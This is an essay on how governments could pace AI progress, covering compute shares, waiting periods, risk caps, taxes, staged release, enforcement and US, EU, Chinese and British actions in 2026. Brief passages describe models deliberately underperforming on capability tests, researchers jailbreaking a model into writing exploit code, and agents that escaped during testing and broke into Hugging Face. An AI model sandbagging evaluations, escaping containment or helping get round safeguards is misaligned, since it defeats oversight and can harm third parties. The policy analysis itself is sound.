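Unlike in a rival country, a government can send auditors into an AI laboratory at home, demand the company's records and fine it for lying. But it first has to decide what to limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and to choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

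In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made one of the more specific attempts to design a limit. It describes four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, a nine-month lag before a model may help with AI research, and a cap on risk. All four limit work inside AI laboratories rather than directly limiting release or adoption.

### Slowing work inside the laboratory

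During the pause, companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Auditors would look for any large job that wasn't serving a customer. A company could partly evade the rule by generating training data before the pause and saving it for afterwards. Its engineers could also keep finding more efficient ways to run models. The AI Futures Project therefore treats a pause as a stopgap while the government sets up something better.

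A short pause may also add little time in the period when preparation is most useful. Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that this period is a "critical window", when a dangerous capability is close enough to study but hasn't arrived. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a six-month pause, so afterwards companies can afford much larger training runs and recover some of the delayed progress. If they are still catching up when the window opens, they pass through it faster than they would have without the pause. In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, this catching up lowers the risk, so Calero is right only if people would have made good use of the time lost from the window.

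The second option would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would have to see what each part of a company's compute was used for. A company could cheat by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model, recording this as customer use, and buying the data back. To prevent that, the AI Futures Project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

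Auditors would also struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much of the work is both. The proposed solution is to require companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share. A company that used it for capability research would then pay for all of the work and give the benefit to its competitors. However, researchers might keep their best code out of these experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the safety work less relevant to real models. The AI Futures Project would start with a 5% share and exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's architecture.

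A fixed percentage also becomes a weaker limit as companies buy more chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research. If its total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a 5% cap would hold its research compute below the original amount for only 22 months. Under the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose, that time would be about a year. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of rapid self-improvement by a year. They consider this too short to make AI safe but useful for negotiating something more durable.

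Limits on compute also miss improvements in how efficiently companies use it. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says such improvements account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that the government measure models' capability, using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the shares accordingly. Companies could make their models do badly on the tests on purpose, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the models extra training on the test tasks.

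OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text, as measured by its loss or perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measures a model only after its first stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve science problems and write code. So a company could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much better at AI research.

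Auditors enforcing the nine-month lag would have to examine what each new model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. An engineer might use the new model to speed up the company's training software and describe the work as product maintenance. Exceptions for safety research would create more opportunities to mislabel work, so the AI Futures Project would drop them if they proved too easy to abuse.

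An advantage of the lag is that it slows progress most if AI is greatly speeding up research. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will have much effect have little reason to object, because if they are right, losing access to new models would barely slow researchers down. Compared with the compute shares, the lag allows faster progress at first and slower progress later, when models are more dangerous.

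A badly chosen threshold could make the lag ineffective, though. A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, combines a research compute cap with a lag, but both cover only models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they warn that a new model just below the threshold can probably already beat a larger one from several months earlier. A company could then use small new models for its research, and the lag would hardly affect it. It could also leave the research to start-ups that the bill doesn't cover and get the results from them.

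### A cap on risk

The AI Futures Project's last option is to limit danger directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below, for example, 1% a month. The limit would also restrict training and laboratory use, but only to the extent that they were dangerous.

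A risk limit of 1% a month is very high. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42%. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that could destroy an aircraft. Per hour, the AI limit is about 14,000 times as high, and the outcome would be far worse. The AI Futures Project chose the 1% limit as an example of what the US might manage without losing its lead over China.

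A risk cap is attractive because companies could comply by becoming safer instead of slower. A company might switch to a design that was ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, or withdraw a model that it caught misbehaving. Amodei has come to a similar view. In September he suggested pacing development by either capping research compute or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the thresholds because they reward safety, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

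But assessors would have to judge everything that affects the risk, including models that don't exist yet. A company could evade the cap without hiding any chips, by persuading the assessors that its models were safe. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the AI Futures Project's own blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under commercial pressure, assessors would probably approve models anyway, and companies would continue as before with official approval. Westover also compares waiting for a model to fail its assessment to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may not work as well as the driver expects.

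Westover's first objection seems decisive for now. Auditors can miscount the chips a company is using for research, but assessors can be much further off about the chance of a catastrophe. A cap on research compute is cruder, but a government could enforce it sooner.

### Amodei's waiting period

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a shorter lag. The law would forbid a company to use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed. He suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and would let a qualified agency increase it substantially. Häggström quotes this passage alongside Anthropic's own promise to wait 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the same figures and attributes the gap between the proposed wait and Anthropic's own partly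 to pressure from investors. Parekh notes that Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days.

Lifland estimates that the legal version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

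The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two, but a 60-day wait would gain far less.

Even a short wait can leave time for testing before a model starts work on its successor. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic's wait of 14 calendar days contains ten business days, half that minimum, which may be enough to find an obvious problem.

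annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, explains how an auditor could enforce a wait. The company would send the auditor a fingerprint of each version of a model, a short code calculated from its exact weights. The company could then use that version only for safety tests until the required number of days had passed. In an emergency, such as an attack by another AI that only the new model could stop, the auditor could allow early use for that purpose.

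A company might try to avoid the wait by improving its model in steps, each too small to count as a significant advance. The fingerprint proposal addresses this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so small steps can add up to a significant advance. It would let a company keep training a model during its wait, partly because forbidding this could encourage the company to submit fewer versions for testing.

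### Limits on release and adoption

After the staged release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, for approved partners only and made Claude Fable 5 generally available. Anthropic keeps requests to both models and their answers for at least 30 days so investigators can examine them if a customer misuses either model. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, improved.

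To make staged release a legal limit, a government would have to define who qualifies for early access and what conditions must be met before everyone else gets it. It would also have to watch for shared accounts. The software firm NineTwoThree says that an unauthorized group got into a restricted Anthropic model on the day it was announced, through a contractor working for one of about 40 partners. A company blog is weak evidence, but the risk is plausible because every partner has employees and suppliers. Staged release can delay misuse by most people but may not stop a determined attacker.

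A government could instead limit adoption sector by sector, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend for uses that could do great damage. Accountants might use a new model immediately while schools waited for evidence from a trial. Many sectors already have inspectors who could check compliance, though this would control official adoption much better than private use. Inspectors could see whether a school had bought an AI tutor, but not whether its pupils were using a chatbot at home. A bank that couldn't let AI approve loans might also get around the limit by having an employee approve whatever the AI recommended.

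Calero proposes taxing AI deployment to slow job losses. A flat tax on every use of AI would also discourage tools that help people do their jobs, so he would tax only models above a certain capability and raise the rate for stronger ones. This assumes that more capable models are more likely to replace workers. If employment data showed that job losses depended on the amount of AI in use, regardless of its capability, he would make the tax flat. If AI wasn't replacing workers, he wouldn't impose the tax.

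A tax based on AI models' capabilities would raise money for displaced workers just as revenue from taxes on wages might be falling. But the tax office would need to measure how capable each model was, and there is no simple way to do that. A cheap model that makes many attempts at a problem may do better than an expensive one that makes a single attempt.

### Whether to use a cap or a tax

A cap limits how much of an activity companies can do, but the cost of meeting it is uncertain. A tax sets the cost of doing a little more and lets companies choose the amount, so the total is uncertain. The economist Martin Weitzman set out the choice between the two in 1974.

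Suppose the first unit of research compute is worth $100 million to a company after its own costs, and each further unit is worth $1 million less. Without a limit, the company would use 100 units. Either a cap of 60 units or a tax of $40 million a unit would reduce that to 60. Now suppose the government misjudged the value of research, and every unit is worth either $20 million more or $20 million less than it thought.

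| | Cap of 60 units | Tax of $40 million a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Research is worth less than expected | Uses 60 units and gives up a next unit worth $20 million | Uses 40 units and gives up a next unit worth $40 million |
| Research is worth what the government expected | Uses 60 units and gives up a next unit worth $40 million | Uses 60 units and gives up a next unit worth $40 million |
| Research is worth more than expected | Uses 60 units and gives up a next unit worth $60 million | Uses 80 units and gives up a next unit worth $40 million |

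If every unit does $40 million of harm to other people, the tax gives the right amount in all three cases. The cap costs society $200 million whenever the government's guess is wrong, by blocking research worth more than the harm or allowing research worth less. But if the first 70 units do no harm and any more cause a catastrophe, the cap prevents the catastrophe, while the tax allows it when research turns out to be unusually valuable.

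For this reason, Calero prefers caps against catastrophes and taxes against harms that grow steadily, such as job losses. He would cap the compute each company can use for research in a year, with a rising tax just below the cap. A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it could manage faster progress safely. He would also cap individual training runs. By one estimate, for a single laboratory in one year, final training runs used only about 10% of research compute, so a limit on training runs alone would not restrict most of the experiments that produce better algorithms.

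The damage from job losses may not grow as steadily as Calero assumes. If an economy can find new work for 1.5 million people a year, the first 1.5 million job losses each year do little lasting damage, but the next million do a lot. A cap would then suit jobs too, if officials knew roughly how many losses the economy could absorb. They probably don't, which is a good reason to start with a tax and adjust it.

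A tax leaves AI to those who value it most, whereas a cap on adoption needs officials or an auction to decide who gets it. Leaving AI to those users is an advantage when the most valuable uses are harmless, but it could be a disadvantage for research compute, because the companies willing to pay the most may be the closest to recursive self-improvement. A tax also slows companies less if AI becomes more profitable, so the government would have to keep raising it.

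In principle, a government could cap total research compute and let companies trade permits, as some governments do with carbon emissions. But if a start-up sold permits to a frontier laboratory, the sale could increase the risk without breaking the cap, because the same amount of compute is much more dangerous there. Carbon trading doesn't have this problem because a ton of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from.

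### When slowing research speeds up adoption

Requiring companies to use more of their compute to serve customers slows research but can speed up adoption, which proponents seldom mention. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving compute away from capability research raises the customers' share from 19% to 51%, or 2.7 times as much compute. The AI Futures Project's 70% minimum would give customers 3.7 times as much. If total compute normally doubled every six months, customers would get that amount about 11 months earlier than they otherwise would.

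The company would have to find buyers for all of it, probably by cutting prices. More employers would then find it worthwhile to automate, but a limit meant to protect jobs is supposed to slow adoption.

The effect might be small if something other than price keeps firms from adopting AI. A hospital that needs two years to reorganize its records won't finish sooner because AI is cheaper. Slower research would also delay stronger models, so the rule would bring forward the job losses that today's models can cause and postpone those that only stronger models could cause. Since many firms have barely begun to use today's models, the rule could still bring forward many job losses.

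People who worry mainly about delaying AI's benefits may see this as an advantage, because customers would get more of those benefits during the slowdown. The company would also earn more revenue, and could spend some of it on chips for research once the rule ended.

A government that wanted to slow both research and adoption should combine a tax on deployment with a cap on research compute rather than with a customer minimum. A customer minimum would force companies to sell AI while the tax discouraged people from buying it, so companies would have to absorb much of the tax through lower prices. A cap would leave a company free to serve more customers, do more safety research or buy fewer chips.

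The best choice of limit therefore depends on which argument the government accepts.

| Reason for a limit | Limit that fits it best | Stage it slows | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs disappear too fast | A tax on deployment above a capability level | Adoption | Open-weight models and foreign services |
| Harms appear late and can't be undone | Permission by sector, with caps that rise as evidence arrives | Adoption | Private use of general-purpose models |
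| Defenses against misuse aren't ready | Staged release | Release | Shared or stolen access |
| Researchers can't yet control the models | A cap on research compute, with a waiting period | Training and use inside the laboratory | Mislabeled compute and small models |

### Checking on the companies

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want outside auditors to have roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has voluntarily given METR similar access. METR found that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast, according to the Straits Times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern,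 especially under a policy meant to slow AI down. A law could instead require auditors to give the evidence to a regulator without publishing it.

AI could do some of the auditing. The AI Futures Project suggests an AI auditor could read a company's confidential records, report whether the company had broken the rules, and then have its memory wiped, which is impossible with a human auditor. The regulator would need to make sure the company hadn't trained the auditor to be lenient.

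Enforcement would naturally start with compute records, since companies already track their chips closely. An auditor can subtract verified customer use from the total to estimate how much compute is left for research. Small errors in that estimate matter more when the limit is tight. If a company is allowed to use only 5% of its compute for research and disguises another 5% as customer service, it doubles its research compute. Under a 15% cap, disguising the same share increases research compute by a third. A very strict cap therefore needs better monitoring, perhaps including devices that measure traffic between chips.

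SB 27 shows how enforcement can lag behind a limit. Lifland and colleagues point out that its compute cap would start in April 2027, but independent checks of companies' compute reports would start only in October 2028. Until then, companies would report their own figures using a method of their choice. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue if that is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, $1 million a day adds up to 0.7% of revenue, so the company might accept the fine for one violation unless the percentage is substantial.

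Whistleblowers could report violations that auditors miss. The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties, staff interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify a company's compute shares. If 50 people know about a violation and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know, that chance falls to 23%. Automation could therefore make whistleblowers less useful when the limit matters most, so a government shouldn't rely on them alone.

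None of these methods works well on an open-weight model once people are running it on their own machines. Open-weight models also limit how high a deployment tax can be. If a closed model costs $10 for a task and a business can do the same task with an open one for $7, any tax above $3 will drive the business to the open model. Raschka estimates that open models catch up with the best closed ones in about three months, so a tax on today's strongest models might slow adoption only briefly.

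Users can also avoid the tax by turning to foreign services. A government could reduce this avoidance by collecting the tax from the business that uses AI instead of the company that sells it. Many countries already collect value-added tax this way on services that firms buy from abroad. The same rule could cover open-weight models that large employers run themselves, since tax inspectors can examine the employers' computers and electricity bills. It would do little about freelancers with foreign subscriptions or multinationals that move the work to offices abroad.

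## What governments have done so far

No government seems to have passed a general cap on how fast AI may be developed, released or adopted. In June 2026, however, the US government delayed customers' use of three leading models by two to three weeks each. It did so without any new law and did not restrict training.

| | Executive order of June 2 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limited first release of GPT-5.6 |
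|---|---|---|---|
| What it slowed | Release of models that are good at hacking | Use of two models already released | General release |
| For how long | Up to 30 days before outside partners get access, then no fixed period | 19 days for most users | 13 days |
| Legal basis | No statute; companies take part voluntarily | Export control law | A request from the White House |
| Evidence | Classified tests | A report by Amazon researchers | Nothing published, apparently |

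### The June executive order

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability worried officials in April, and by May the White House had drafted an order on testing such models before release. In Lawfare, the legal scholar Frazier called the draft's testing provision "conspicuously hands-off". Donald Trump signed the final version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2.

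Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to judge how good a model is at hacking, and the agency's director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. Companies don't have to take part, and the order expressly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

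The order sets no date for public release, although the law firm King & Spalding, like many others, describes the 30 days as a wait before it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the trusted partners' head start has no time limit, so a model could stay with them and the government indefinitely. The article also cites press reports that cutting the first period from 90 days to 30 was critical to winning over the industry. That cut was a smaller concession than it looked, because the second period can be any length.

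The order addresses only the release of models and only the risk of hacking, so a model that could help make biological weapons might not be covered. Companies can train models and use them internally as before. The order also promotes adoption, and one provision would help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

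On June 12, three days after Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter barring every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version for approved partners. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers, as it explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both were unavailable within hours, which shows that a government can stop the use of a closed model quickly.

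*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license to export something. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but covered foreigners from every country.

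The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks said this could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that it had heard only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

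*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's later tests of other models on the same tasks. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the tests are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government doesn't seem to have published anything that contradicts them. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model.

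The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the controls kept security teams from using the best models to find and fix vulnerabilities. It also noted that other companies' models with similar hacking abilities faced no such controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order by recalling that the Pentagon had already "kicked" Anthropic out. His remark makes it harder to trust a decision based on evidence the public can't see, though it doesn't show that the security concern was invented.

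On June 26, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Those promises settled Anthropic's case but gave other companies no standard for their own models.

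### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch. It was the first such request the US government had made of an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. Instead, it started with around 20 companies on June 26, Axios reported. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder.

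OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but argued in a blog post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. The restrictions ended on July 8, and OpenAI made the model generally available the next day.

A 13-day wait delays one release but doesn't make releases less frequent. OpenAI could also still use GPT-5.6 itself during the wait. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they escaped during OpenAI's own testing.

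*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) draws the same lesson from the summer's incidents, which also included attacks on government websites in Australia and the US. It calls for policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research, so that companies would have to run their experiments safely whether or not they planned to release the model.

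### Licensing without published rules

The White House denies that it licenses AI. After GPT-5.6's restrictions ended, an official said that no government permission "is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

By October 2026, the Trump administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework required by the June order but had not published it. Outsiders therefore didn't know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a participating company could still share a model with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Lawfare).

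Conner had made the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system and that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But he argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the next request as optional, because it had just seen the government remove a competitor's best products from the market.

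The timing supports Conner, although OpenAI might have agreed anyway. The official's statement can also be literally true, because a company may not legally need permission but still be afraid to release a model without it. Conner worries more about what officials could do with this power in secret. For example, they could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

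Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, wrote the essay *What Should Be Done* in his newsletter Hyperdimensional on June 26, shortly before he joined OpenAI. He thought the government was right to worry about catastrophic risks, but complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Officials had fired the new head of the government's AI testing center within days of hiring him, and the center's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

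Officials allowed two general releases within two weeks, although Ball had expected them to refuse every one until they had a safety standard. His criticism of the missing criteria still holds, because Anthropic could have tested Fable 5 against published criteria before launch. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since companies could train their models to pass. They have much less reason to hide the procedure, the deadline for a decision or the way to appeal.

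Even short delays are also expensive for developers. Ball points out that they recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that takes three months, Fable 5 was unavailable for about a fifth of that period (19 days). He adds that investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to the whole world. If the government allowed only a hundred or so customers, much of that investment would make no sense.

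California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish a safety plan. Under one proposal, Congress would make this a national requirement. Government-licensed private auditors would then check whether each company followed its plan and how it used AI to build better AI. The government could make certification compulsory, or reward it with protection from some lawsuits or with government contracts.

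Ball would regulate the company instead of each model, partly because a capability that takes enormous computing power today will take much less in a year. Future models may also change continuously, leaving no finished version to approve. His plan would cover the use of AI inside the laboratory, where the June measures had little effect, but it sets a safety standard and does not limit the rate of deployment. Ball concedes that auditors would at first hold companies only to the companies' own rules, but he thinks nobody else yet knows enough to write better ones. He may be right, but he has an interest in that view because he is about to work for one of those companies.

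### What the president can do without Congress

Lawyers disagree about whether the June 12 letter was legal. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5 users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay says it is a considerable stretch to call that a release.

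The government could reply that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train their own, so access does transfer the technology. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, but the rules still don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program in the US as an export.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He calls its authority plausible because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But he doubts that this would justify blocking every answer to every foreigner. He notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already. A company sued over the letter on June 23,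 but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it had the authority to impose them.

Even if the letter was legal, export law would be a poor basis for a general rate limit. A company that learned to check its users' nationality could keep serving Americans at full speed. Export law also has no obvious bearing on how much compute a company may use for training in Texas, or how quickly a hospital in Ohio may adopt AI. The president's emergency economic powers are no better suited, because Congress has excluded "informational materials" from them, and AI outputs may well count as such materials.

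Just Security's article argues that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system not authorized by statute. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has also required agencies to have clear authorization from Congress before deciding questions of great economic importance, and a cap on the growth of AI would surely be such a question. The president can probably delay particular models for a few weeks through orders or pressure, but a lasting limit on training or adoption would need an act of Congress.

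*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) offers another argument for Congress to act. It compares using old laws for new problems to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. It calls on Congress to repair the existing rules and set up an expert agency.

A new law could still be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially hostile to rules that require government permission to publish, and releasing a model's weights may count as publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing law anyway. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave little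 room to regulate open-weight models. A cap on compute is probably safer from this challenge because it restricts how much computing a company does, not what it publishes.

### The proposals before Congress

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, rather than limit the rate of deployment. It would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

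The effect of such a law depends on how it defines what it forbids. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in a headline that the Sanders bill would criminalize today's AI. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, but that is hard to define too. Lorica (2026) asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a company's training software. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a broad definition would forbid much of the company's ordinary work. A narrow definition might be easy to get around, for example by having an engineer approve each step.

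Anthropic's June framework would apply later, when a company wants to release a model. The government could block the release if outside assessors found the risk unacceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. The framework would license releases without setting a pace for them.

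Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in which it said it already saw early signs of recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's main criticism is that OpenAI describes in detail how federal law would override state laws, but says far less about how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds and who would assess it. If Congress passed the plan in that form, state rules could be overridden before the federal tests existed.

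Amodei's November proposals go further than Anthropic's June framework, because the waiting period would also limit the use of new models inside the laboratory. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI models reach the market* (2026) points out that the proposals came months after the Trump administration had targeted his company. His position is less contradictory than it looks, because when Anthropic objected to the June 12 letter, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. The risk is that Congress grants the power without the fair process.

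Conner would guard against this by making any restriction on a model temporary. The government would have to disclose it, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. These safeguards would also suit a rate limit, although a court case could easily last longer than the 19 days that Fable 5 was off the market.

Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, sees more promise in requiring companies to evaluate a model before using it to develop the next one. This would limit use inside the laboratory, and only until the evaluation was finished. But he asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. The lack of an answer to that question also caused trouble in June.

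Trump would probably have to sign any of these bills for it to become law, because Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want heavy regulation and the president to veto it. He hopes this will push both sides toward lighter rules.

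Trump's position has shifted. The June order promises to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A statutory cap on the pace of AI therefore looks unlikely while he is in office, unless another incident changes his mind. But his administration has already shown that it will slow particular models without a statutory cap.

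### Europe, China and Britain

The European Union has a clearer legal power to withdraw a model than the US. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue if it refuses. The power to fine took effect in August 2026, and the Commission doesn't seem to have recalled a model yet. The Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market but couldn't stop a company from training one in the US.

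The Commission also has to know what a model can do. It confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos only on June 1, according to PPC Land (2026), although the model had launched in April. If the unpublished American framework restricts what companies may share with foreign governments, as Conner fears it might, European officials could have to judge models they haven't been able to test.

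China comes closest to a permanent licensing system for AI releases. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls this a veto over which AI products citizens may use and what those products may output. It warns that US officials could gain similar leverage if they vet models before release, because companies with no other way to reach their customers will make concessions.

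The Chinese rules don't apply to research and development that a company keeps away from the public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a more powerful model and use it internally without the approval they require, so the rules do little to slow the race that worries American officials.

Britain is trying to limit dangerous AI development while adopting AI rapidly. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

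The two aims are compatible because one concerns development and the other adoption. But the compact does not specify a speed for either, and both it and India's AI council are still proposals. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain probably will not set a binding limit soon.

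## When a limit would become necessary

A limit on AI becomes necessary when a serious harm is likely, milder measures would fail to prevent it, and slowing down would reduce it. The larger the harm, the less likely it has to be to justify a limit. In the break-even calculation, the probability needed to justify a delay was one-twentieth as high for a permanent harm as for a temporary one.

A government can misjudge the other conditions too. Testing OpenAI's agents on a computer without internet access might have protected Hugging Face without slowing AI down. If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 hardly reduced the harm, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Delay can even increase harm, as it can in Gan's model when a slowdown produces no safety research.

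Officials could judge all this case by case, as they did in June. A legislature could instead set a trigger, a measurable condition fixed in advance that starts, tightens or ends a limit. Companies can plan for a trigger, and officials can't easily use it against a company they dislike.

### Four tests for a trigger

The trigger for a limit should be measurable, so that two competent auditors with the same records agree on whether it has been met. It should come early enough for the government to act before the harm occurs. It should be hard to game, because a company that could lose billions of dollars in a slowdown will look for ways to stay just below the threshold. It should also specify when the limit ends.

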